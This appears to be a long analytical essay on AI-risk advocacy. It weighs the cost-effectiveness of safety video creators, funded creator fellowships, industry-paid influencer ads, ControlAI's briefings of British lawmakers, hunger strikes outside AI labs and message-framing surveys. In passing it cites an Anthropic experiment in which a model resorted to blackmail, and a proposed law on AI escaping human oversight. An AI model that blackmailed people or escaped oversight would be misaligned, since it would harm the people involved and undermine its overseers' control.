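Miles argued for a figure close to the one in the bottom row, which is about 15 times the one in the top row. The bottom figure is too favourable to him because it leaves out the years he worked without pay, and it includes Computerphile's viewers but not what Computerphile spent on making the videos and building its audience. But the top row leaves out most of the time people have spent watching him. The second row is the fairest for his own channel, because its viewing time comes from YouTube's records and its cost includes his labour.

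Abramovitch and Chen calculated that a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes if it is spent paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch. They concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The advertising and wage figures have no quality adjustment, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for channels. On viewing time alone, Miles's original 32 minutes per dollar beat advertising by about four to one, and the rest of his lead comes from the quality adjustment, a factor of 12.

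The evidence for that factor is weak. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, nearly all of whom he met at social gatherings around San Francisco, which AI safety creators they watched. Everybody named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The formula assumes that Miles's typical viewer resembles the people in this circle, but their answers show only that they have watched him. The three careers are better evidence that he reaches valuable viewers, but nobody counted how many people entered the field because of other channels. Rational Animations got an audience quality of 4, and Trazzi thought a threefold gap between it and Miles was too large.

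### How Trazzi's score went from 18 to 389

The ranking first listed Trazzi's TikTok account at 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that the right figure was 389, which he called quality-adjusted. But he later compared the same 18 with another figure in plain viewer-minutes, and the arithmetic only works if all three figures are unadjusted.

Abramovitch and Trazzi disagreed about both the cost and the viewing time used to calculate the score. Abramovitch had put the cost at $24,000. Trazzi said it should be $8,000 because he had worked for only four weeks under his grant, at $2,000 a week. This change alone triples the score. The rest of the increase, about sevenfold, came from viewing time. Abramovitch had asked for viewer-minutes but received only the number of views, so he multiplied these by an average clip length and the share of each clip he assumed people watched. His estimate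 was far too low because Trazzi's longer clips accounted for most of the viewing.

Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but not to the cost. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and Abramovitch thought the unpaid weeks should count at the same rate as the paid ones, for a total of $26,000. Otherwise, any creator could improve his score by not paying himself for a while. Trazzi conceded this point and supplied the total viewing time for the whole period, 4.15 million minutes. That gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, the most defensible of the three figures because the cost and the viewing cover the same weeks.

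Abramovitch and Trazzi never agreed on quality. Abramovitch gave the TikTok account an overall factor of about 0.1, because people scroll through short videos without much thought and the clips came from other people's podcasts. Trazzi answered that 61% of his TikTok audience was over 35 and that more than half lived in rich countries. He first rated the fidelity of his clips at 0.9. After another user objected that no TikTok deserves that rating, he noticed that a respected podcast had only 0.5 on the same scale, and he halved his figure. His overall factor ended up at about 1. With the same viewing and costs, the account scores 16 using Abramovitch's factor and 160 using Trazzi's. A funder could therefore reverse the ranking of two channels by changing quality judgements that no data can settle.

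### Watching and being persuaded

Even a perfect count of viewer-minutes would measure only reach. A minute watched by someone who has believed in the danger for years counts the same as a minute watched by someone who changes their mind, or by someone who just finds the video funny. YouTube shows creators when people stop watching, but not what they believed before or afterwards.

The formula also values every minute equally. A critic in the discussion suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Another said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the second option adds up to more viewing time (240 million minutes against 200 million). Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but he would take the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that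 he values a minute of the long video at least 55 to 65% as much as a minute of the short one, which he considered close enough to equal treatment.

He also asked his critics when they had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Spartz agreed with him and pointed to what advertisers pay. He estimated that a view of a short video is worth 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one, and said that creators of short videos struggle to get their audience to buy a product, let alone join a protest. Advertising rates carry some weight because advertisers are spending their own money. But the rates reflect whether viewers will buy things, and a short video may be enough to make people aware of a danger even if it wouldn't persuade them to buy anything.

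Counting views instead of minutes changes the ranking. When a user ranked the channels by views per dollar, using the original costs, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217. AI in Context had 36, Species 35 and Miles 7. Doom Debates, a podcast in which Liron Shapira argues with guests about whether AI will kill everyone, came last with 1.

Shapira objected that a new show's first year is a poor guide to what it may become, since most of the investment comes before most of the audience. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict plenty of it. That is a sensible rule for a ranking, but a donor who followed the ranking would fund established channels instead of new ones.

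Podcasts with sponsors cause the opposite problem. Abramovitch put the two-year cost of *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast about AI, at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000. Because he subtracts revenue from cost, he divides its viewing time by only $250,000, which triples the score. If the podcast had earned another $250,000 with no extra viewing, its net cost would have been zero and its score infinite. He admitted that this somewhat breaks the formula.

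The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed measuring directly how many people change their minds. In its surveys, he wrote, an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing a media item. He applied that rate to the audience of the Observatory's media work and estimated that 1.8 million people had changed their minds. The method measures the right thing, but the total can't be trusted. The 22% comes from survey participants who were shown the item, while the audience figure comes mostly from circulation numbers. He conceded that these might be too high, and many people who buy a newspaper never open a given article.

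Counting actions, such as the 2,000 emails, avoids most of these problems, because a creator can track how many viewers follow a link. But it is biased towards requests that take seconds. Abramovitch believes that people often need one to three years of contact with such ideas before they change careers. If he is right, the video that prompts someone to apply for a job will get credit that earlier videos deserve.

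### Grants, fellowships and sponsored videos

Funders began spending on digital media while these arguments continued. For about a decade, wealthy donors worried about AI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading universities, governments and other elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute set up a programme for digital media. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. Rational Animations had by then told Abramovitch that it had spent about $4.4 million in total.

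ControlAI, which also meets lawmakers directly, paid established creators for access to their audiences. All the videos on its own channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 together. A single paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The creators had spent years building their audiences, so the gap doesn't mean that ControlAI's own videos were 200 times worse. Without knowing the price, outsiders can't tell whether the deal was better value than an advert. Green remains sceptical about extinction from AI despite the sponsorship.

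The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of what they posted in that time to be about AI's impact on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The fellows included former climate campaigners and a woman who had made videos about books. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT, was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London. She talks mainly about AI at work, and about 70% of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora. These viewers probably wouldn't come across an interview with an AI researcher, so a minute of her videos may be more likely to reach someone new than a minute of such an interview.

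In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into a former hotel in Berkeley for a month-long programme, which Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* described in an article of the same name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, paid part of the cost. Fellows lived there free of charge but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. They could choose any subject, and the organisers insisted that they did not have to mention AI, because the organisers wanted creators with loyal audiences who might come to care about AI by themselves. The organisers also hoped to have famous friends to call on later.

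Most fellows never had a hit, and the most viewed video on the programme's feed was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and usually posts about hair and fashion, made a video about the Hugging Face break-in. The organisers wanted this kind of result, but it is only one example. One organiser, keltan, hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising. The organisers had not done a full review when Transformer's article came out, so it is too early to say whether the programme did.

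CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the fellows, doubted that such a programme could reach people who didn't already agree with its founders. In CJ's view, most people who are angry about AI resent Silicon Valley for forcing it on them, and the founders come across as part of Silicon Valley. Becca, a fellow and opera singer, went to a protest against the AI race and felt the same "ick" that her friends feel whenever AI comes up.

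Jess and Sophie, two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom, started a podcast about it and gained 30,000 followers across their accounts, according to Shapira's *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*. Their clip about ChatGPT's odd tendency to mention goblins got a million views. Most viewers evidently did not become followers, which fits Trazzi's experience.

### "Blackmail" and "murder"

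Spartz's change of title shows how seeking views can make a title less accurate. He had some basis for the word "murder", which he said came from a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper, but that detail was not the paper's main result. Many more people see a title than watch the video, and those who scrolled past this one could not tell that the behaviour came from an experiment or that the original story was about blackmail.

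His account is still good evidence that titles matter, since a failed video became his hit after only its title changed. But the recommendation software may have picked the video up for some other reason, and creators are more likely to talk about changes that worked. Spartz has since moved further towards fiction, with videos that imagine how a superhuman AI might take over. He told the audience in Berkeley that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

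Abramovitch and Chen's formula doesn't discourage this. Fidelity measures how well the intended message gets across, and alignment measures whether the evaluator likes that message, but neither measures whether the message is true. Replacing "blackmail" with "murder" multiplies the views and probably doesn't change the other factors, so a donor who went by the score would reward it. Trazzi had been drawing up his own criteria for judging creators before the ranking appeared, which included accuracy.

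Accurate videos can still reach a large audience. A big success of the July programme was a TikTok by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver that corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. It got over 6 million views, and he posted a follow-up that added nuance. The correction was favourable to the AI industry, although NessAiver was a fellow of a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us.

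### Team Human

On 3 October 2026 a group of creators began asking their viewers to sign a statement. Spartz founded the campaign, Team Human, with Mario Joos and Oliver Gilpin, and the Center for AI Safety supports it. The statement says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, proposes tracking the specialised chips that advanced AI needs and setting up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

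The website advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. The engineer and entertainer Mark Rober has 83 million of them, over a quarter, and the science channel Kurzgesagt has 26 million. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that the total does not measure how many different people subscribe or how many have signed. Someone who subscribes to five of the channels is counted five times, and many subscribers will never see the appeal.

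If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the statement would have 300,000 names, more than twice as many as the Future of Life Institute recorded for its superintelligence statement. The actual number is unknown. The Center for AI Safety's press release on the campaign's launch gave no figure. According to the website, the Center would deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn, but neither group seems to have announced a total or a delivery since.

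The form improves on a simple list of names because it asks for an email address and a postcode, so that the Center can send each signature to the signatory's own representative and the organisers can contact people again. But the creators do not all want the same thing, which was also a weakness of the 2023 pause letter. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, signed because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Jenny Hoyos signed to fight AI-generated misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment.

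### Who pays, and whether viewers know

AI companies' allies have paid creators as well. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes many proposed limits on AI. In 2026 a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The suggested script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

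The public knows this because the agency made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about it in *WIRED*. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. Long excerpts appear in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which is openly critical of the network.

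The title also oversimplifies OpenAI's role. The company says it has given no money or other support to the super PAC or its non-profit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the super PAC $25 million, in what the company calls a personal capacity. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message, which OpenAI disputed.

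Two influencers who posted for the campaign labelled their videos as advertisements but did not say who had paid. One told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Viewers could not work out from the label why someone had paid for the message. A mother who hears another mother praise American AI would probably judge the advice differently if she knew it came from the industry's political arm.

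AI safety groups have been more open about who pays, at least when reporters ask, and they mostly buy something looser than a script:

| Programme | What creators get | What they agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Frame Fellowship | Eight weeks of support | 60% of posts about AI's impact on society |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | A month's free housing | One short video a day on any subject |
| Team Human | No payment for signing, according to the campaign | To support the statement |
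| Build American AI | $5,000 offered for a TikTok video | To present China's AI as a threat |

Diario TI reports that, according to Team Human, the Center for AI Safety also separately sponsors some creators' videos about AI safety, which the creators must label. A viewer might therefore see a creator's paid video about the danger one week and the same creator's unpaid appeal for signatures the next. The creator may well be sincere in both, but the payment for the video makes it harder to call the appeal independent.

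A loose agreement can also produce uniform messages. Ronny Fernandez, who helped run the July programme, said he would encourage fellows to make videos arguing against taking extinction seriously if that was their view. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and found none that argued this. Fernandez worried that fellows would agree with organisers they admired. He and his co-organiser, the writer Aella, chose nearly all the fellows, and people who think fears of extinction are nonsense were unlikely to apply.

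Most of the fellows are unbothered when critics call this astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that passes for a spontaneous one. "That does fit the technical definition," one said. The investor Marc Andreessen called the movement around the programme a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm helps to fund Leading the Future and had finished an eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks earlier.

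The evidence on the two sides differs in quality. Lorenz saw Build American AI's offer because its agency sent it to her by mistake or bad luck, whereas much of what is known about the safety groups' payments comes from the groups themselves and from reporters they gave access to. Nobody has published one of ControlAI's contracts. But nobody has reported an AI safety group using tactics like the later ones attributed to the industry side. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be enemies. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as an extreme opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. If the connection is right, a group funded by the industry's allies had ties to an account using the kind of rhetoric that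 OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed on doomers.

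## One person contacting lawmakers or protesting alone

One person with no audience or budget can still write to lawmakers and ask for meetings. An advocate who does this reaches a few dozen people, while a video might reach millions, but lawmakers can ask questions in parliament, propose amendments and vote on them.

Several people have described how they contacted lawmakers or their staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while he worked at the Center for AI Safety. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, covers her work for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. By early 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings. Yanni Kyriacos, an AI safety advocate in Australia, wrote about a meeting with the country's assistant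 defence minister, which he arranged by sending one email.

### From cold email to follow-up

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and there weren't many of them. She did better by contacting people she had no prior connection with. Akash sent one short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. It named his employer and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI. So many people replied that he thought other advocates were missing an opportunity.

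The offices that reply fastest may not be the most important. A critic in the discussion of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* pointed out that Akash hadn't mentioned committees, which decide whether most bills advance. Akash agreed that committees were extremely important, especially for anyone promoting a particular bill.

Many lawmakers don't answer the first message because it gets buried in their inbox, so García Martínez kept writing. Nobody got angry with her, and some people thanked her for it.

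Her briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and usually two people from ControlAI gave them. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. British MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so their offices rarely had anyone who could read up on the subject. She and Akash both found people grateful for a chance to ask basic questions.

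García Martínez starts by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. She doesn't open by claiming herself that AI could cause human extinction, because a lawmaker has no reason to believe that from a policy adviser they have just met. One parliamentarian was surprised to find Bill Gates on the list. García Martínez then says that she too was unsettled to see people building the technology among the signatories, and explains what worries them. If the lawmaker suspects the executives of hype, she points to Hinton and to employees who gave up shares so they could speak.

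Akash also used the statement after it came out. Unknown advocates could use it to invoke the authority of famous scientists, and they were still doing so in private meetings years after newspapers had stopped covering it.

Some lawmakers and staffers have doubts that are unrelated to the experts. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. García Martínez answers such remarks with questions, such as whether boards always prevent harm, because people often don't notice an assumption until they have to defend it.

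An advocate also needs something to ask for. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say they could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do. She now mentions possible next steps early. Akash went to Washington with ideas for licensing advanced AI but no draft bill, and staffers kept asking for one. His response to the consultation was more than 20 pages long. If he went again, he would bring draft legislation, a one-page summary and business cards.

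Kyriacos made the most precise request of the three. He asked the assistant minister to email the AI minister and recommend an AI safety institute, and the assistant minister said he would. Australia announced such an institute in November 2025. Several other countries already had one by then, and no public evidence links the decision to this conversation. But the meeting took so little effort that it would have been worth having even with a small chance of success.

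Akash and García Martínez both warn that politeness doesn't show whether a meeting achieved anything, since neither lawmakers nor staff will tell a visitor that it was a waste of time. The critic in the discussion wrote more bluntly that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. It is safer to judge by what people do, such as introducing a colleague, sharing a draft or supporting a campaign in public.

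By that standard, Akash had modest results. Two staffers introduced him to members of Congress. About four people, three Democrats and one Republican, cared a lot about extinction and could help with legislation. He thinks finding them was most of what the trip achieved. Many of the others took the danger seriously and were glad somebody was working on it, but had no plans to do so themselves. They had the attitude he hoped for, but AI was one of about a hundred priorities for them.

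### ControlAI's 125 signatories

ControlAI asked British lawmakers to sign a statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The staffers and MPs who first saw it said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had therefore signed. The listed signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

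About three staff worked on this, and they held more than 160 meetings. According to the assessment, about 48.5% of the people they met then signed. This rate leaves out politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting, and those who signed by email or before the meeting started, so it is lower than the 78% you get by dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings. If all 160 meetings were with different people who had not yet signed, they produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so came by other routes. The number from meetings is probably a little lower, because some meetings were with officials, such as staff from the prime minister's office.

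In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met signed. If she counted the same way, the rate in the following year must have been about 60% to bring the average up to 48.5%. ControlAI may have become better at explaining the problem, or AI may have been in the news more. Signing is also easier once many others have signed.

Nobody has published how many lawmakers ControlAI wrote to, so the share of them who signed is unknown, but it must be lower than 48.5%. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore five emails.

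The campaign also encouraged the public to write to MPs. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. The assessment attributes 5 to 10 signatories to these emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent, compared with about one for every two meetings. The emails may still have been worthwhile, because each takes a volunteer a few minutes and costs ControlAI almost nothing. They may also have persuaded some MPs to accept a meeting, in which case any resulting signatures were attributed to the meetings.

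García Martínez took part in most of the meetings, so these results are good evidence of what one capable person can do, but weaker evidence of what a beginner should expect. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and hearings on superintelligence followed. This suggests the method does not depend entirely on her, though the employee presumably benefited from ControlAI's experience in Britain.

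### Was it unusually fast?

The assessment concludes that ControlAI ran one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The assessment discloses all this and invites criticism, but it also recommends giving ControlAI more money.

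They compared it with eight other campaigns. Two of these collected pledges from local councillors or voters and aren't really comparable. For the rest, dividing the totals in the assessment by time and by staff working on Parliament gives these rough rates:

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Per year | Per year for each staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
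| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Results UK, on international development | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |

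ControlAI does well here, but it isn't clearly ahead. The Big Ask recruited more people per year, though with a much larger staff. Zero Hour may have been just as efficient, because nobody knows whether one or two of its people worked on Parliament. ControlAI's rate also depends on its start date. The assessment counts 16 months from December 2024, but ControlAI's website gives November 2024, and García Martínez has elsewhere given September. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 75 a year, which is below the People's Pledge's rate.

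The campaigns also asked for different things. Supporters of the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that an MP can sign with almost no effort or risk, while members of the Conservative Environment Network only endorsed broad principles. Signing a warning about extinction carries more risk of ridicule, so ControlAI's total is more impressive than the same number of signatures on a motion.

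The assessment is less convincing when it claims that ControlAI started with none of the other campaigns' advantages, such as celebrity supporters or existing public concern. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, but its staff brought a list of Nobel laureates and chief executives to every meeting. They could also cite a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

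The paper acknowledges that some lawmakers might have come to the same view without a briefing. It says this is unlikely to explain much, because it could find no similar group of legislators in any other country in the spring of 2026. But the Hugging Face break-in later prompted bills from both parties in the US Congress, so an incident can evidently persuade lawmakers too, though the briefings in Britain came first.

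### From signatures to legislation

ControlAI describes its work as a funnel from cold outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally action in Parliament. Some signatories have completed every stage. Browne (2026), in a commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argued for an international prohibition on superintelligence, which went further than the statement he had signed. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction in January 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, reported in July that the former MP Luciana Berger was leading the campaign there. Lords debates put the government's position on record but do not oblige it to act.

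The most concrete result was an amendment to a government cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input and tabled it on 18 March 2026 as New Clause 12 (NC12). Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Most open letters lack this kind of link to an official act.

The full text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. They would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would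 also have reported every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI that can escape human oversight.

The Commons debated NC12 along with many other amendments on 16 June, but MPs never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, all on other amendments, which were all defeated. One of them, a Liberal Democrat proposal for a strategy on digital sovereignty, failed by 255 votes to 77. An amendment with a dozen sponsors could not pass without the government's support. The bill then passed its third reading. A month later, senior lawmakers complained that it still had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*).

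Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, who both signed ControlAI's statement, proposed amendments to bring AI products within the bill's scope, according to a list published by UK Parliament. Sobel introduced a separate bill, written by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little time and usually lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

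ControlAI had mostly briefed backbenchers and members of the Lords, but ministers decide which amendments succeed. Between late 2024 and late 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI. In December 2025 the government still said existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The signatures have not changed the law so far, but they may yet matter, because some backbenchers later become ministers and a government with a small majority has to listen to those who don't.

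### Do letters and calls change votes?

None of these accounts has a control group, but political scientists have run experiments on contacting legislators. Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, randomly chose which New Hampshire state legislators would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails raised support in the key votes by about 20 percentage points. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a similar experiment in Michigan with phone calls about a school anti-bullying bill and found a rise of about 12 points.

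These effects on actual votes are large for such a cheap method. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so chance could have made the effect there look considerably bigger or smaller than it was. Both experiments also involved modest bills that were about to come to a vote. A British MP whose party has told her how to vote has less freedom than a state legislator in New Hampshire, and she seldom has a bill on superintelligence to vote on.

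Contacting lawmakers probably works partly because they don't know what their voters think. In a 1963 study, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinion in congressional districts with what their representatives believed it was. On foreign affairs the correlation was only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. On civil rights, which was widely debated at the time, it was 0.63. Extinction from AI is more like foreign affairs in this respect, so an office may learn something new from even a few letters.

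A Pittsburgh resident founded a small coalition of local groups, which took two to six hours a week. In 2026, a congressional staffer told the resident that he was already worried about AI and had been urging his boss to take it more seriously. The congressman kept answering that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority. Letters from the district might show him that, whereas another expert briefing would not have.

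Advocates generally advise people to write their own letters instead of signing a template. Templates may account for up to 90% of lawmakers' mail, and offices treat the effort behind a message as a sign of how much the sender cares. In one survey of congressional staff, about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personal messages would be enough for an undecided member to consider a request. The advice is reasonable, but it rests mainly on what staffers say influences them. They may overstate how open-minded their offices are, and a member who considers a request may still not vote for it.

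ControlAI's online tools make it easy to write to a politician. If offices judge messages by the effort behind them, each of these emails has less influence, which might be one reason it took more than 1,000 of them to get one signature. Another likely reason is that an MP can agree with a constituent's email without signing anything.

### Two hunger strikes

An advocate who can't get a meeting, or doesn't want to ask for one, can protest. In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to abandon the race to build ever more powerful AI, and he asked Amodei to meet him. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, whose videos the previous section described, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Another activist, Denys Sheremet, soon joined him.

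Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. This promise would have required nothing of DeepMind unless its rivals made it too, so it addressed the fear of falling behind competitors, which the 2023 pause letter had not resolved.

Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Reichstadter continued for about a month. Neither got what he asked for. Google DeepMind gave reporters a general statement about the benefits of AI and said safety was a priority, and Anthropic carried on as before. A year later Amodei wrote an essay calling for a slower pace, but no evidence connects it to Reichstadter's protest outside his office.

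The hunger strikes did better at attracting publicity. The Verge and Business Insider covered them, although neither man had Hinton's standing or Coxon's inside knowledge of a company. Each additional day without food gave reporters something new to write about. Nobody measured whether readers came to agree with the strikers.

Research on protest suggests why the companies could ignore them. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report about a demonstration. The politicians moved most towards the protesters' position when the crowd was large and its members agreed with one another. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to study the Tea Party rallies of April 2009 in the United States. Rain reduced attendance in some places, more or less at random, and Republicans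 won more votes the following year where it had stayed dry. Both studies found that the number of protesters matters, and a hunger striker cannot show numbers, despite showing more commitment than almost any marcher.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property drew attention to a cause but reduced public support for it. This drawback applies less to hunger strikes like those of Reichstadter and Trazzi, who put only themselves at risk. Some people may still have thought them fanatical, or worried that others would copy them.

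Hunger strikes have been more effective when the striker was in prison, because the authorities holding him would have to answer for his death. Support from a movement has also helped. While Bobby Sands was on hunger strike in a prison in Northern Ireland in 1981, some 30,000 people voted to send him to Parliament. The hunger strikers outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind were free to leave, so executives could wait for them to stop.

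## Which messages change minds: the experiments

People who warn about AI have to choose what to talk about first. A campaigner with 45 minutes of an MP's time or a creator with a one-minute video can open with extinction, jobs or children. Researchers call this choice framing, and several groups have tested different framings on survey respondents.

The experiments seem to contradict each other, mostly because the researchers asked different questions. In one study, extinction came last out of six themes. In another, people who read a frightening article about catastrophic AI became more supportive of regulating it. In a third, an argument about music production raised people's estimates of the danger from AI more than two genuine arguments for that danger did.

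### Jobs first, extinction last

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners asked 1,063 American adults which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Trippenbach and colleagues had written 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. On average, the messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The messages about existential risk did worst.

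The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (60 showings ÷ 18 messages), and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

MaxDiff gets a lot of information out of each answer. Suppose someone sees messages A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least. The researcher then knows that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, all except B and C. It also prevents people from giving every message a similarly high score, which often happens with rating scales.

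But MaxDiff can't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. The simplest way to score it is:

**score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown**

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. The scores therefore rank the messages against each other but don't measure how well any of them persuades people or moves them to act. The test also had no control group.

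The ranking is useful to someone who has room for only one sentence on a leaflet, but it doesn't justify the paper's claim that messages about existential risk are "ineffective". The large gap between jobs and extinction appears only when people have to choose between them. In Seismic's June 2025 survey, which let people express several concerns, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about losing control of AI is about as common.

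Each theme's score also depends on just three sentences. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score. People picked the other two about as often for most compelling as for least. Three clumsy sentences about extinction could likewise have lowered that theme's score. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style of wording, and existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, so clumsy wording probably doesn't fully explain its low score.

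Existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's summary that it was the worst theme across all demographics is slightly overstated. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while the theme of weapons of mass destruction did well mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

### Do warnings about jobs make people act?

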